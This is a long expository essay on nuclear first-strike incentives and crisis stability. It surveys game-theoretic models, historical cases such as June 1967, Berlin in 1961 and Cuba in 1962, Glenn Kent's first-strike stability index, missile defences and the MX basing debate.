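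Suppose the United States deliberately adds to the background risk by using its missiles to persuade Soviet leaders that there is a 5 per cent chance of an American first strike if a war in Europe goes badly for the United States. That may make them less willing to start the war. But if a war has already begun and their own h is 0.96, their threshold is 4 per cent, so the same 5 per cent gives them a reason to strike first.

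Uncertainty also affects when governments back down. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) examined crises between states that can both retaliate, where the danger is that events get out of control. He defined a state's *resolve* as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept to prevail. With the payoffs in the table, a state's resolve is about 18 per cent, because an 18 per cent chance of −100 and an 82 per cent chance of 10 are together worth about as much as backing down. If backing down were worth −40, its resolve would be about 45 per cent.

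When both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one backs down at the start and there is no crisis. Crises occur when each state thinks it is probably the more resolute, so each holds out a little longer in the hope that its rival will back down. The option to back down is a weaker safeguard against war when each government is waiting for the other to use it.

### Bargains that neither side can trust

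War wastes lives and money, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they fail is that a first-strike advantage can leave no settlement that both sides would keep.

Invented numbers can illustrate his model. A and B are dividing territory worth 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2. A will keep a settlement only if its share is at least its chance of winning when it attacks first, minus 0.2. B will keep one only if A's share is at most A's chance of winning when B attacks first, plus 0.2.

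| A's chance of winning if A attacks first | A's chance of winning if B attacks first | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If attacking first brings no advantage, any settlement that gives A between 0.30 and 0.70 will hold. A moderate advantage halves this range. In the last row, A wants at least 0.55 and B will allow at most 0.45, so no settlement can last. An even split would give each side 0.5, compared with 0.3 if both attacked at once, but either could get 0.55 with a surprise attack.

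In general, no settlement will hold when attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the damage war would do to both sides combined, measured as a share of the value of what they dispute. Since the chance of winning can't rise by more than 1, some settlement will always be stable if war would do each side damage worth more than half that value. A nuclear war would do more damage than that in almost any dispute.

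A nuclear first strike may also offer a different kind of advantage, mainly by reducing the attacker's own losses, a case Fearon treated separately. Smaller losses for the attacker narrow the range of settlements but never close it as long as attacking still involves some loss. For example, if the loss from attacking first fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and each side had an even chance of winning, shares between 0.45 and 0.55 would still hold. This is the bargaining version of an h just below 1.

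Such a settlement can still collapse if each side expects the other to attack anyway. Fearon thought it farfetched that two governments would let this happen, since they could talk to each other. But Baliga and Sjöström warned that reassurance may not work when the advantage of striking first is large.

*Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990* (Glasser, 1986) begins with a speech that the Greek writer Xenophon recorded about 2,400 years ago. A Greek commander tells the Persian leader Tissaphernes that their armies are watching each other like enemies, although neither seems to intend any harm, and that frightened people have done terrible damage by striking first. He proposes that they talk. Tissaphernes later invited the Greek generals to his tent, seized them and had them killed.

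A first-strike advantage can also stop governments from sharing the facts that would make a settlement possible. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately, and Japan had much better intelligence than Russia. According to Fearon, Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to do the same. If Russian leaders had known how strong Japan was, they might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

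Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but their countries had been at peace for years with the same armies and railways. During the July crisis, the leaders did not worry about being struck first until quite late, and they also saw political disadvantages in striking first. Fearon thought the advantage mattered because it left less room for a settlement, so that a few mobilisations and threats were enough to commit both sides to war.

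He considered preventive motives more common. A declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. Powell (2006) later traced preventive and preemptive wars to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The shift might take years in the preventive case, but it happens within hours in the preemptive case, where a state loses its advantage if it lets its enemy strike first.

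### Three wars out of 67

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked itself in the near future. He found three, or about 4 per cent: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967. The attackers had other motives in all three. Reiter thought that governments usually hold back because attacking first harms them politically, for example by losing them the support of allies.

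*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure because it counts both kinds together. It estimates that 29 per cent of 79 major wars since the Napoleonic Wars were one or the other, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how the wars are classified. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. Compared with Reiter's three cases, these figures suggest that most of the wars in the combined count were preventive, which agrees with Fearon's impression.

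Neither count can rely on what governments said in public. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, governments that start wars nearly always believe they are acting defensively. Historians have to work out from private records whether leaders expected an attack within days, feared a slow decline or wanted territory.

Reiter's count is good evidence that preemption explains few wars. It is weaker evidence that frightened rivals with vulnerable forces seldom fight, because that rate also depends on how many such rivals there were. Three wars would be alarming if only six pairs of states since 1816 had both exposed forces and a strong fear of immediate attack, but reassuring if 300 pairs did. Nobody has a reliable count of these pairs, since a crisis that ends quietly leaves less evidence of what each side feared.

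### June 1967

Israel and Egypt closely resembled the example of two states with bombers on open runways. Egypt had about 420 combat aircraft, nearly all of them parked without shelters. Israel had about 200, crowded onto a few bases within a short flight of Egyptian airfields. Each air force had a good chance of catching the other on the ground.

The crisis began in mid-May, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved his army into the Sinai desert after a false Soviet report that Israel was preparing to attack Syria. He then told the United Nations force on the border to leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Egyptian commanders planned air strikes on Israel for 27 May, but Nasser cancelled them after warnings from Washington and Moscow. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

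Israel attacked at 7.45 on the morning of 5 June. The Egyptian dawn patrols had just landed, and many senior officers were on their way to work. Israel sent nearly every combat aircraft it had and kept only about a dozen to defend its cities and bases. The pilots first bombed the runways so that Egyptian aircraft could not take off, then attacked the aircraft. By about noon they had destroyed nearly 300 of them. Later that day they destroyed Jordan's small air force and more than half of Syria's. Israel lost 19 aircraft.

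Egypt had a two-to-one lead in aircraft, but only about 30 per cent of its planes survived, and many of those had no usable runway.

On 2 June Nasser told his commanders that Israel would probably strike within days and that Egypt would have to absorb the first blow, because attacking first might bring the United States into the war. His air force commander objected that the blow could be crippling. The Egyptians expected to lose about a fifth of their aircraft but lost more than three times that many. Nasser had exposed forces, a strong fear of attack and a chance to strike first, but he decided to wait, partly for the political reason that Reiter emphasised and partly because he badly overestimated how many aircraft would survive.

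Fear of attack explains only part of Israel's decision. Egyptian troops were massed on the border, Israeli ministers did not know that Nasser had decided to wait, and losing the air force on the ground would have been a disaster for a small country. But a CIA assessment of 26 May found that Israel could control the air over Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did. On that estimate, many people would die if Israel waited, but it would probably still win the war. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff in 1967, said in 1968 that he did not think Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, a minister at the time of the decision, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

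Israel's leaders had other reasons to fight. They had said for ten years that they would treat closing the straits as an act of war. They had called up so many reservists that the economy could not run normally for long. They feared that if they accepted the blockade, Nasser would demand more and the Arab armies would grow stronger. In the payoff model, all these pressures lowered the value of peace.

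The first-strike advantage explains the timing and method of the attack better than it explains the decision to go to war. Egyptian aircraft were just as exposed in late May, when the Israeli cabinet split evenly over whether to attack, yet Israel waited another week while the United States looked for a diplomatic solution. But the advantage made war more attractive once diplomacy seemed to be failing. If ministers had expected a long air campaign with heavy losses, they might have kept waiting.

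### Berlin in 1961

During the Berlin crisis, American leaders had a large first-strike advantage over the Soviet Union. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end Western access to West Berlin, and in August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces alone, so American officials had to consider how a local fight might become a nuclear war.

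The existing American war plan would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, eastern Europe and China. Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's national security staff, thought this plan was useless for a crisis over Berlin. In early September he outlined a much smaller surprise attack with Wohlstetter's former colleague Henry Rowen, by then at the Pentagon. It had 88 aiming points: 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 bases from which the bombers would leave for the United States, and two points at each of up to eight ICBM sites. A few dozen bombers would fly in at low altitude to avoid Soviet radar. Kaysen estimated that the attack would kill between half a million and a million Soviet citizens, far fewer than under the existing plan.

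On 19 September Kennedy asked his generals whether the United States could attack with 15 minutes' warning or less if it decided to escalate a fight over Berlin. The next day Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told him that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. Power also believed the Soviet Union might have many more missiles than American photographs had shown.

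This is the dilemma Blackett described. If Power was right about hidden missiles, the attack could not disarm the Soviet Union. If he was wrong, the Soviet Union was too weak to be planning a surprise attack, and the United States had little reason to strike out of fear. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, worried that even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities such as New York and Washington. The attack would also have left most of the medium-range missiles facing Europe intact. Some of Kennedy's advisers found the idea appalling, and his counsel Theodore Sorensen reportedly called the official who brought him the study crazy.

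Soviet leaders had much more reason to be afraid but little to gain by striking first. Their 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and their bombers could have killed millions of Americans but could not have prevented overwhelming retaliation. In Ellsberg's terms, their critical risk was close to 100 per cent. The United States had a much larger first-strike advantage but faced little danger of a deliberate Soviet attack.

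Both sides also had ways to avoid a fight. The wall kept East Germans from leaving but did not touch West Berlin, and Kennedy privately said it was a great deal better than a war. In October Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a settlement. The crisis ended much as we would expect from Powell's argument, because each side was far better off stepping back than fighting a nuclear war.

### Cuba in 1962

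A year later the United States was further ahead. In October 1962 it had about 170 ICBMs, more than 100 missiles on submarines and over 1,300 bombers. The Soviet Union had a few dozen ICBMs and about 150 long-range bombers. Khrushchev was secretly placing medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to narrow this gap. The missiles were a new threat to American bomber bases, but they were also an easy target because they stood in the open and took hours to prepare for launch.

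Kennedy and his advisers spent days discussing a surprise conventional air attack on the missile sites, but they did not seriously consider a nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. On 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that the military could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles.

Destroying 90 per cent of the targets would have been an excellent result in most wars, but each surviving launcher in Cuba could have fired a warhead far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb at an American city. The Soviet force there eventually had 24 launchers. If an attack had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, two or three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8 per cent. The Americans had probably not found all of the missiles either.

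According to notes of the same meeting, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, argued for starting with a blockade because a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor and might provoke a Soviet response that led to general nuclear war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the Pentagon's public reading room, likewise suggests that moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its early nuclear monopoly. In Schelling's terms, this aversion lowers h. It was not decisive for everyone, since the Joint Chiefs kept recommending an air attack.

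Khrushchev also rejected what he took to be a proposal for a first strike. Fidel Castro expected an American attack within one to three days. On the night of 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union should never let them use nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev replied on 30 October that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war in which the Soviet Union would have suffered terribly and Cuba would have burned. By then he had agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

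Castro's reasoning was close to the logic of preemption. Khrushchev rejected it because a Soviet first strike could not have prevented American retaliation, which is also why the weaker side in Berlin had little to gain from striking first. Khrushchev also had a way out he could accept, while Castro, whose country faced the invasion, thought he himself had none.

The crisis was still dangerous. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from American records that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision to start one, and that they accepted some of this risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Powell says leaders in such crises can be very reluctant to raise the risk and even more reluctant to give in. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, apparently without permission from Moscow, and another American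 plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Leaders on both sides were trying to end the crisis by then, but they did not fully control it.

### How much a few cases can show

Berlin and Cuba count against the idea that a large first-strike advantage makes war almost inevitable. So do the 1950s, which Glasser calls the most generally accepted example of crisis instability. A few years after Wohlstetter's base study, the Strategic Air Command held a surprise exercise to test whether its bombers could escape a Soviet attack. According to Glasser, no aircraft took off in time.

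A few crises that end peacefully cannot show whether the risk of a first strike is low or moderate. If each crisis had a 10 per cent chance of leading to a first strike, two crises would both end peacefully 81 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent. Two peaceful outcomes are therefore only slight evidence for the lower risk.

The two crises are not independent either, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were in charge both times. Different studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes this partly to the different logics of different crises, and warns against treating them all alike. A crisis in which leaders are tempted to strike first needs to be analysed separately from one in which they fear losing control, and Cuba in 1962 involved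 far more of the second danger than the first.

Fear may also have prevented some crises. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Rivals who know that a border clash could tempt one of them to launch have a strong reason to avoid the clash. If so, the danger partly explains the lack of wars, and historians will find few crises between vulnerable nuclear rivals, mostly involving governments that were unusually careful or unusually willing to take risks.

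Historical evidence is scarcest for the situation that worried Schelling and Wohlstetter most, in which leaders with vulnerable forces believe that a nuclear attack is probably hours away. Kennedy and Khrushchev never seem to have been that certain. Nasser came closest, in a conventional conflict, but he waited. Israel was the side that attacked, though it was less afraid of an imminent strike and had several other reasons to fight.

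Small risks also add up over repeated crises. The chance of at least one nuclear first strike over ten crises is about 10 per cent if the risk in each crisis is 1 per cent, and about 65 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The cases so far are compatible with either level of risk per crisis.

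## Scoring two arsenals and choosing safer forces

Because even small risks add up, governments have a reason to choose forces that leave neither side much to gain by attacking first. In the late 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general at RAND, worked with two research assistants, Randall DeValk and David Thaler, to develop a way to score forces by this standard. Kent thought that leaders who feared an attack in a crisis would compare how they would fare if they went first with how they would fare if they went second. American planners usually asked whether attacking would leave the Soviet Union worse off than staying at peace, which Kent considered the wrong comparison for a crisis.

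In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler compared the two costs for different American and Soviet forces and used their judgment to mark the dangerous combinations on a graph. A year later, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, Kent and Thaler replaced the marked areas with a single number.

### From weapons to an index

Kent explains the calculation in his memoir, RAND's *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). It has four steps.

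1. Find each side's best first strike. The attacker begins with the targets that destroy the most enemy weapons for each one fired, such as submarines in port. It then moves on to bombers on the ground and missiles in silos, and stops when its remaining weapons would be more useful against the rest of the country.
2. Convert the weapons each side has left into damage, as a share of everything the other country values, including its people, industry, leaders and conventional forces. Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage about 80 per cent of American value but only 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was more spread out.
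3. Work out what the war costs each side, using the formula

   cost = damage to self + λ × (1 − damage to the enemy).

4. Divide each side's cost of striking first by its cost of striking second, and multiply the two results:

   index = (A's cost if first / A's cost if second) × (B's cost if first / B's cost if second).

The weight λ (lambda) measures how much leaders mind the enemy escaping damage, compared with suffering damage themselves. Kent set it at 0.3. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and an index of 0 means at least one side could attack without suffering any damage or letting the enemy escape any.

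The table shows two invented cases in which both sides have identical forces, so each side would inflict as much damage by striking first as it would suffer if it struck second.

| | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to self if first | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Damage to self if second | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cost if first | 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.63 | 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.91 |
| Cost if second | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 1.02 | 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.94 |
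| First divided by second | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Index | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The second-to-last row shows each side's ratio, which equals Ellsberg's critical risk if peace involves no loss. Leaders with the vulnerable forces should attack if they think an enemy attack is more than 62 per cent likely, while those with the survivable forces should wait unless they are at least 97 per cent sure of one. Kent's index is therefore the product of the two governments' critical risks.

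### Why fewer weapons may not be safer

American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s scored well, even on an ordinary day with many submarines in port and many bombers off alert. Neither government could have expected to save much of its country by attacking first. *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (Chrzanowski, 1991) reached a similar conclusion about the forces the United States would keep under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Even if a Soviet attack caught those forces off alert and the United States launched no silo missiles before the attack hit, about 2,500 working American weapons could still reach their targets.

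Kent and colleagues also found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability by itself and could make it worse, because the type of weapon and its basing matter more than the total. Suppose a country has 20 missile submarines and keeps 10 of them at sea. If a treaty cuts the fleet to 10 and the navy still keeps half at sea, only 5 are safe from a surprise attack, and the enemy needs fewer weapons to destroy the ones in port. If the navy keeps 8 at sea instead, the number safe from attack falls only from 10 to 8. A ban on mobile land missiles would do similar harm, because attackers have trouble finding them. Kent and colleagues therefore wanted any cuts to come with better basing.

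Kent also concluded that cheating can make a first strike less attractive. If each side knows that the other has hidden extra missiles but does not know where, neither can destroy them. This conclusion was even less welcome, and the team decided not to emphasise it.

Kent also advised leaders to send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert early in a crisis, although many people think alerts make war more likely. The index supports his advice because it counts only how many weapons would survive. An alert may reduce what a rival would gain by striking first, but it may also make the rival more afraid, because the rival cannot be sure whether the bombers are preparing to escape or to attack. He preferred forces that are safe every day, because they require no such decision in a crisis.

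### Missile defences and the weak reply

President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983 to protect the whole United States from ballistic missiles, and supporters argued that such defences would make the nuclear relationship more stable. Kent tested this claim with invented forces. In his example, the Soviet Union has 7,000 missile warheads, of which 5,000 are accurate enough to attack silos. The United States has 2,000 warheads in 1,000 silos and 3,000 on submarines at sea.

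Without defences, a Soviet attack on the American silos would destroy nearly all the missiles in them, but the 3,000 submarine warheads would still land on the Soviet Union. Suppose that each side can shoot down 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union fires 5,000 warheads at the silos, 1,200 get through and 800 American silo warheads survive. With the 3,000 on submarines, the United States can fire back 3,800 warheads, all of which the Soviet defences can stop. If the Soviet Union waits and the United States fires all 5,000 of its warheads, 1,200 will land. So the Soviet Union escapes missile damage only by striking first.

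A defence that could never stop a full attack can thus still stop a weakened reply. In Kent's calculations the index was lowest when both sides had middling defences, able to stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads for the United States and 2,000 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union. When Kent showed a chart of these results to a senior official in the missile defence programme, the official pointed near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be." The index rose again when both sides could stop almost everything, but they would have to pass through the dangerous range to get there.

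Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally reduce stability. They thought a small defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without reducing stability, but the first phase of the American plan seemed too large. They also thought any attempt to move to a world dominated by defences would require effective bombers on both sides, since missile defences cannot stop bombers.

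### What a single score can hide

Changing λ can reverse the ranking of two pairs of forces, such as the vulnerable forces in the table and a pair of much smaller arsenals. With the smaller arsenals, each side would suffer damage of 0.18 if it struck first and 0.30 if it struck second.

| | Larger vulnerable arsenals | Smaller arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Index if λ = 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Index if λ = 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

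The larger arsenals look safer if leaders care only about their own losses, but the smaller ones look safer if leaders also mind the enemy escaping damage. Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, calls the weight given to this second concern a measure of aggressiveness. He admits that the main reason for adding the two kinds of damage together is that the results look plausible and do not depend too much on the weight. But in *Variation of Strike Incentives with Damage Preferences*, he found that the combined total for striking first varies directly with the weight. An analyst should at least repeat the calculation with several weights.

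Multiplying the two ratios can also hide a dangerous imbalance. An index of 0.38 might describe two governments that would each strike at a 62 per cent risk of attack, or one that would never strike out of fear and another that would strike at 38 per cent. If the more nervous government in the second pair saw a 50 per cent risk, it would strike, while neither government in the first pair would strike at that risk. Reporting the two ratios separately would solve this problem with no drawback.

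The index works less well for a government that wants to attack for gain. Kent found that it stays fairly high when only one side has strong missile defences, because that side does well whether it strikes first or second and the other side does badly either way. Yet the defended side could attack almost with impunity. The index doesn't reflect this danger because it only compares striking first with striking second, and doesn't account for whether a government prefers war to peace.

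Canavan's version does count the value of peace. For a government that wants to damage its rival, peace has a cost because the damage is left undone. With λ at 0.6, that cost is 0.38 on his scale. He imagined two equal forces, each with 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones. As the number of warheads on each vulnerable missile rises from one to three, the index falls to about 0.4. Above about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, striking first has a lower cost than peace, which is Schelling's case of h above 1.

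Even then, neither side in Canavan's model wants to start a confrontation unless it is confident of striking first. With five warheads on each vulnerable missile, a side loses 0.33 if it goes first and 0.74 if it goes second. An even chance of each gives an expected loss of about 0.54, which is worse than peace. A government would need to be more than 88 per cent sure of going first before it wanted the confrontation. Doubt about surprise has the same effect in Schelling's model.

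Adding more countries makes a single score harder to interpret. In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) measured the incentives of all the major nuclear powers in every possible coalition. Canavan found that a strong power may be tempted to strike a very weak one because it would suffer little damage in return, and the weak one may be tempted to strike before it loses its few weapons.

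In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) thought analysts gave the forces themselves too much weight. He wrote short stories that ended in a plausible nuclear first strike and compared them with research on how people make decisions. In most of the stories, leaders acted from desperation or fatalism, often because they had decided total war was certain and close. Kent would have accepted much of this, since he treated stress, bad information and misread intentions as separate causes of war that he could not put into numbers. Davis also granted that with very unstable forces a leader's dangerous conclusion might be correct, in which case better reasoning would not help.

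### Comparing the remedies

A government can reduce the danger by lowering the gain from a first strike, lowering the background risk of attack, or giving leaders more time to decide. The table compares seven remedies. When one side protects its weapons, it lowers the other side's first-strike advantage, so the second column shows whose advantage changes.

| Remedy | First-strike advantage (h) | Background risk (P) and time to decide | Main weakness |
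|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening launchers | Lowers the rival's | More time | Better accuracy can cancel it |
| Dispersing or moving launchers | Lowers the rival's | More time, but more accidents are possible | The rival can add warheads or improve its tracking |
| Missile submarines | Lowers the rival's a great deal | Most time | A few boats carry many weapons, and orders may not reach them |
| Single-warhead missiles | Lowers both sides' | Less pressure to fire early | High cost per warhead |
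| Limits on missile defences | Keeps both sides' from rising | Little direct effect | Both sides stay open to accidental launches |
| Inspection | Little effect alone | Can remove some suspicions | Can show an attacker where to aim |
| Protecting the rival's forces | Lowers one's own | The rival has less to fear and more time | Less chance of limiting damage if war comes |

After the alarm of the late 1950s, the United States used several of these remedies at once. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, Schelling recalls that the country kept bombers ready to take off on warning and replaced large, unprotected Atlas missiles with Minuteman and Polaris.

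Hardening can work quickly. Leitenberg (2026) points out that a country may for years be able to destroy an enemy's unprotected missiles, then lose that ability when the enemy moves them into hardened silos. If a stronger silo halves the distance from which a warhead can destroy it, a 94 per cent chance of destroying the silo falls to 50 per cent. But an attacker who doubles its accuracy cancels the gain, so hardening has to keep pace with accuracy.

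Submarines at sea avoid this race as long as the enemy cannot find them. Chrzanowski worried about relying on them too much after deep cuts, which would leave "too many eggs and too few baskets". A shared technical fault or a breakthrough in tracking could affect every boat at once. He thought a mix of submarines, bombers and land missiles was useful insurance against this. He also warned that if a small force depends on a few intelligence and communication centres to use its weapons well, those centres become tempting targets.

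In the earlier silo arithmetic, single-warhead missiles were poor targets and missiles with several warheads were attractive ones. *Choice Between Deterrence and Defense* likewise assumes that an attacker must use more than one single-warhead missile to destroy one that is hardened and widely spaced from others. Arms-control experts have therefore long regarded multiple-warhead missiles in silos as especially dangerous. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) disputes this view because the view assumes that both sides build their forces to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage to themselves. The objection is fair if neither government would ever attempt a disarming strike. But a government cannot easily verify that about its rival, and removing multiple-warhead missiles from silos reduces the need for trust.

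The American staff paper *Stability* (1958) used a mathematical model of missiles attacking missiles to develop criteria for judging how well inspection systems guard against surprise attack. Inspectors can confirm that no attack is currently being prepared, but their list of launch sites would also help an attacker choose targets. Inspection therefore helps most when the inspected weapons would still be hard to destroy.

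Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, proposed that enemies should cooperate to make each other's retaliatory forces more secure. He accepted the uncomfortable consequence that weapons able to destroy cities but not missiles may be safer for both sides, because they are useful for retaliation but not for a disarming attack. Many officials found it hard to want the enemy's forces to be more secure. Around 1985, an American government working group criticised an arms-control plan by Kent because it "allowed, and even encouraged" the Soviet Union to make its forces less vulnerable. Kent protested until the group removed the sentence.

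Davis recommended changing targeting policy as well as weapons. Plans to destroy the enemy's leaders and command system are meant to strengthen deterrence. But a country is much more likely to hit those targets in a first strike than in retaliation, so such plans give both sides a reason to attack first. He also wanted planners to remind leaders constantly that even a successful first strike would not save their country. Such reminders take almost no resources, but the advice is sound only as long as the claim is true.

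### Schelling's case for a higher missile ceiling

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a treaty allowing each side 800 missiles could be safer than one allowing 200. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. One missile aimed at each target leaves half the force, two leave a quarter and three leave an eighth.

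| Missiles allowed to each side | Missiles needed to leave the victim about 100 | Extra missiles an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | almost none |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

With a ceiling of 200, an attacker could bring the victim down to the minimum using only the missiles the treaty allows, and hiding a few more would take the victim below it. With a ceiling of 800, the attacker would have to build and hide 1,600 extra missiles, which inspectors would be much more likely to notice. So a higher ceiling can make a treaty less sensitive to cheating.

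The argument depends on accuracy and on single warheads. If each attacking missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing one at each target would leave only 80 missiles even under the ceiling of 800. If each missile carried ten warheads, 240 missiles could deliver the 2,400 shots in the last row, well within the limit. Larger arsenals would also cause far more destruction in a war and create more chances of an accident. A smaller force that the enemy cannot find avoids these problems. A hundred missiles on submarines at sea would meet Schelling's minimum on their own.

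### Where to put the MX

The United States argued for years over the MX, a large and accurate missile with ten warheads, because nobody could agree on a safe place to keep it. *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* (2008) describes the fear behind the programme, which was officials' worry that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. In the mid-1970s American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet count as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. At the time, the United States still had more strategic warheads in total, and its forces were better able to survive an attack.

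In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters were occupied. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying a shelter, an attacker firing one at every shelter would make a bad trade, using 4,600 warheads to destroy an average of 160 missiles carrying 1,600 warheads. But with 14,000 warheads, the Soviet Union could aim three at every shelter and expect only one or two missiles to survive. The plan would therefore work only if Soviet warheads were limited or the United States was willing to keep building shelters. Many people in both states opposed it, and Reagan cancelled it in 1981.

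His administration next proposed placing 100 missiles so close together that the first nuclear explosions would destroy or deflect the warheads arriving behind them. Congress refused to pay for it. In 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting the missiles in existing silos and developing a small single-warhead missile to deploy later. The commission argued that the Soviet Union could not easily surprise both the silos and the bomber bases, because an attack timed to catch one would warn the other. Congress eventually allowed 50 MX missiles, and the smaller missile was cancelled when the Cold War ended.

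This was a poor result if the aim was to discourage a first strike. One hundred Soviet warheads, two for each silo, could be expected to destroy 48 of the 50 missiles and the 480 warheads on them. The MX was a valuable target, and because it could destroy Soviet silos, it also gave Soviet leaders a new reason to fear an American attack. Ellsberg had found the same two faults in the unprotected missiles that the United States sent to Europe. Supporters of the MX replied that the Soviet Union already had such missiles, and that the United States needed to match them to reassure its allies and to bargain effectively.

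Soviet planners may never have been as tempted as these averages suggest. Bennett (1980), in *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, included the uncertainties about Soviet performance that other studies left out, and concluded that any attack on American ICBMs would be very risky for the Soviet Union. Blackett had made the same objection with weaker statistics. Bennett's conclusion makes the MX in silos look less dangerous, but it weakens the original case for building the missile, since the older missiles were safer than their critics feared.

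### Is stability the right goal?

In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (*Texas National Security Review*), Gavin (2026) argues that American governments never fully wanted stability and often had good reasons not to. His first example is Schelling himself, whose memo on limited nuclear use President Kennedy read in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis. The memo treated such use mainly as a way to frighten Soviet leaders, and only secondarily as a way to destroy targets. Paul Nitze later objected that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, the United States would answer with twelve, and eventually someone would decide to exploit the advantages of a first strike.

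Schelling recommended both safer forces and deliberate risk, and Gavin is right that the two often conflict. But this conflict does not make the analysis of first strikes wrong. When both sides' forces are secure, a government that deliberately raises the risk of war gives its rival little reason to attack first, though the same threat may push the rival over its threshold for attacking if those forces are vulnerable. Nitze's sequence is most dangerous when forces are vulnerable.

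Gavin also thinks that Schelling and other strategists misread history. Japan's attack in 1941 was a tactical surprise, but it followed American demands that both governments knew were likely to lead to war. Most historians now think that the First World War resulted from political decisions and that military timetables mattered less than strategists once believed. The superpowers reached a rough settlement over Germany in 1963, when the United States had a large nuclear advantage, and their relations worsened after the arms treaties of 1972. The SS-20, a mobile missile that the Soviet Union deployed in the late 1970s, was hard to destroy and so met one of the usual tests of stability, but it still caused a political crisis in western Europe.

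This is strong evidence against expecting secure forces to produce good relations, but weaker evidence against trying to remove the incentive to strike first. Kent claimed only that the design of the forces should not be a cause of war. Ellsberg had already allowed for politics in his table, since a government has more reason to attack if it faces disaster by staying at peace. Two governments may come to the point of war over a quarrel unrelated to their weapons, and vulnerable weapons can still make waiting look too dangerous.

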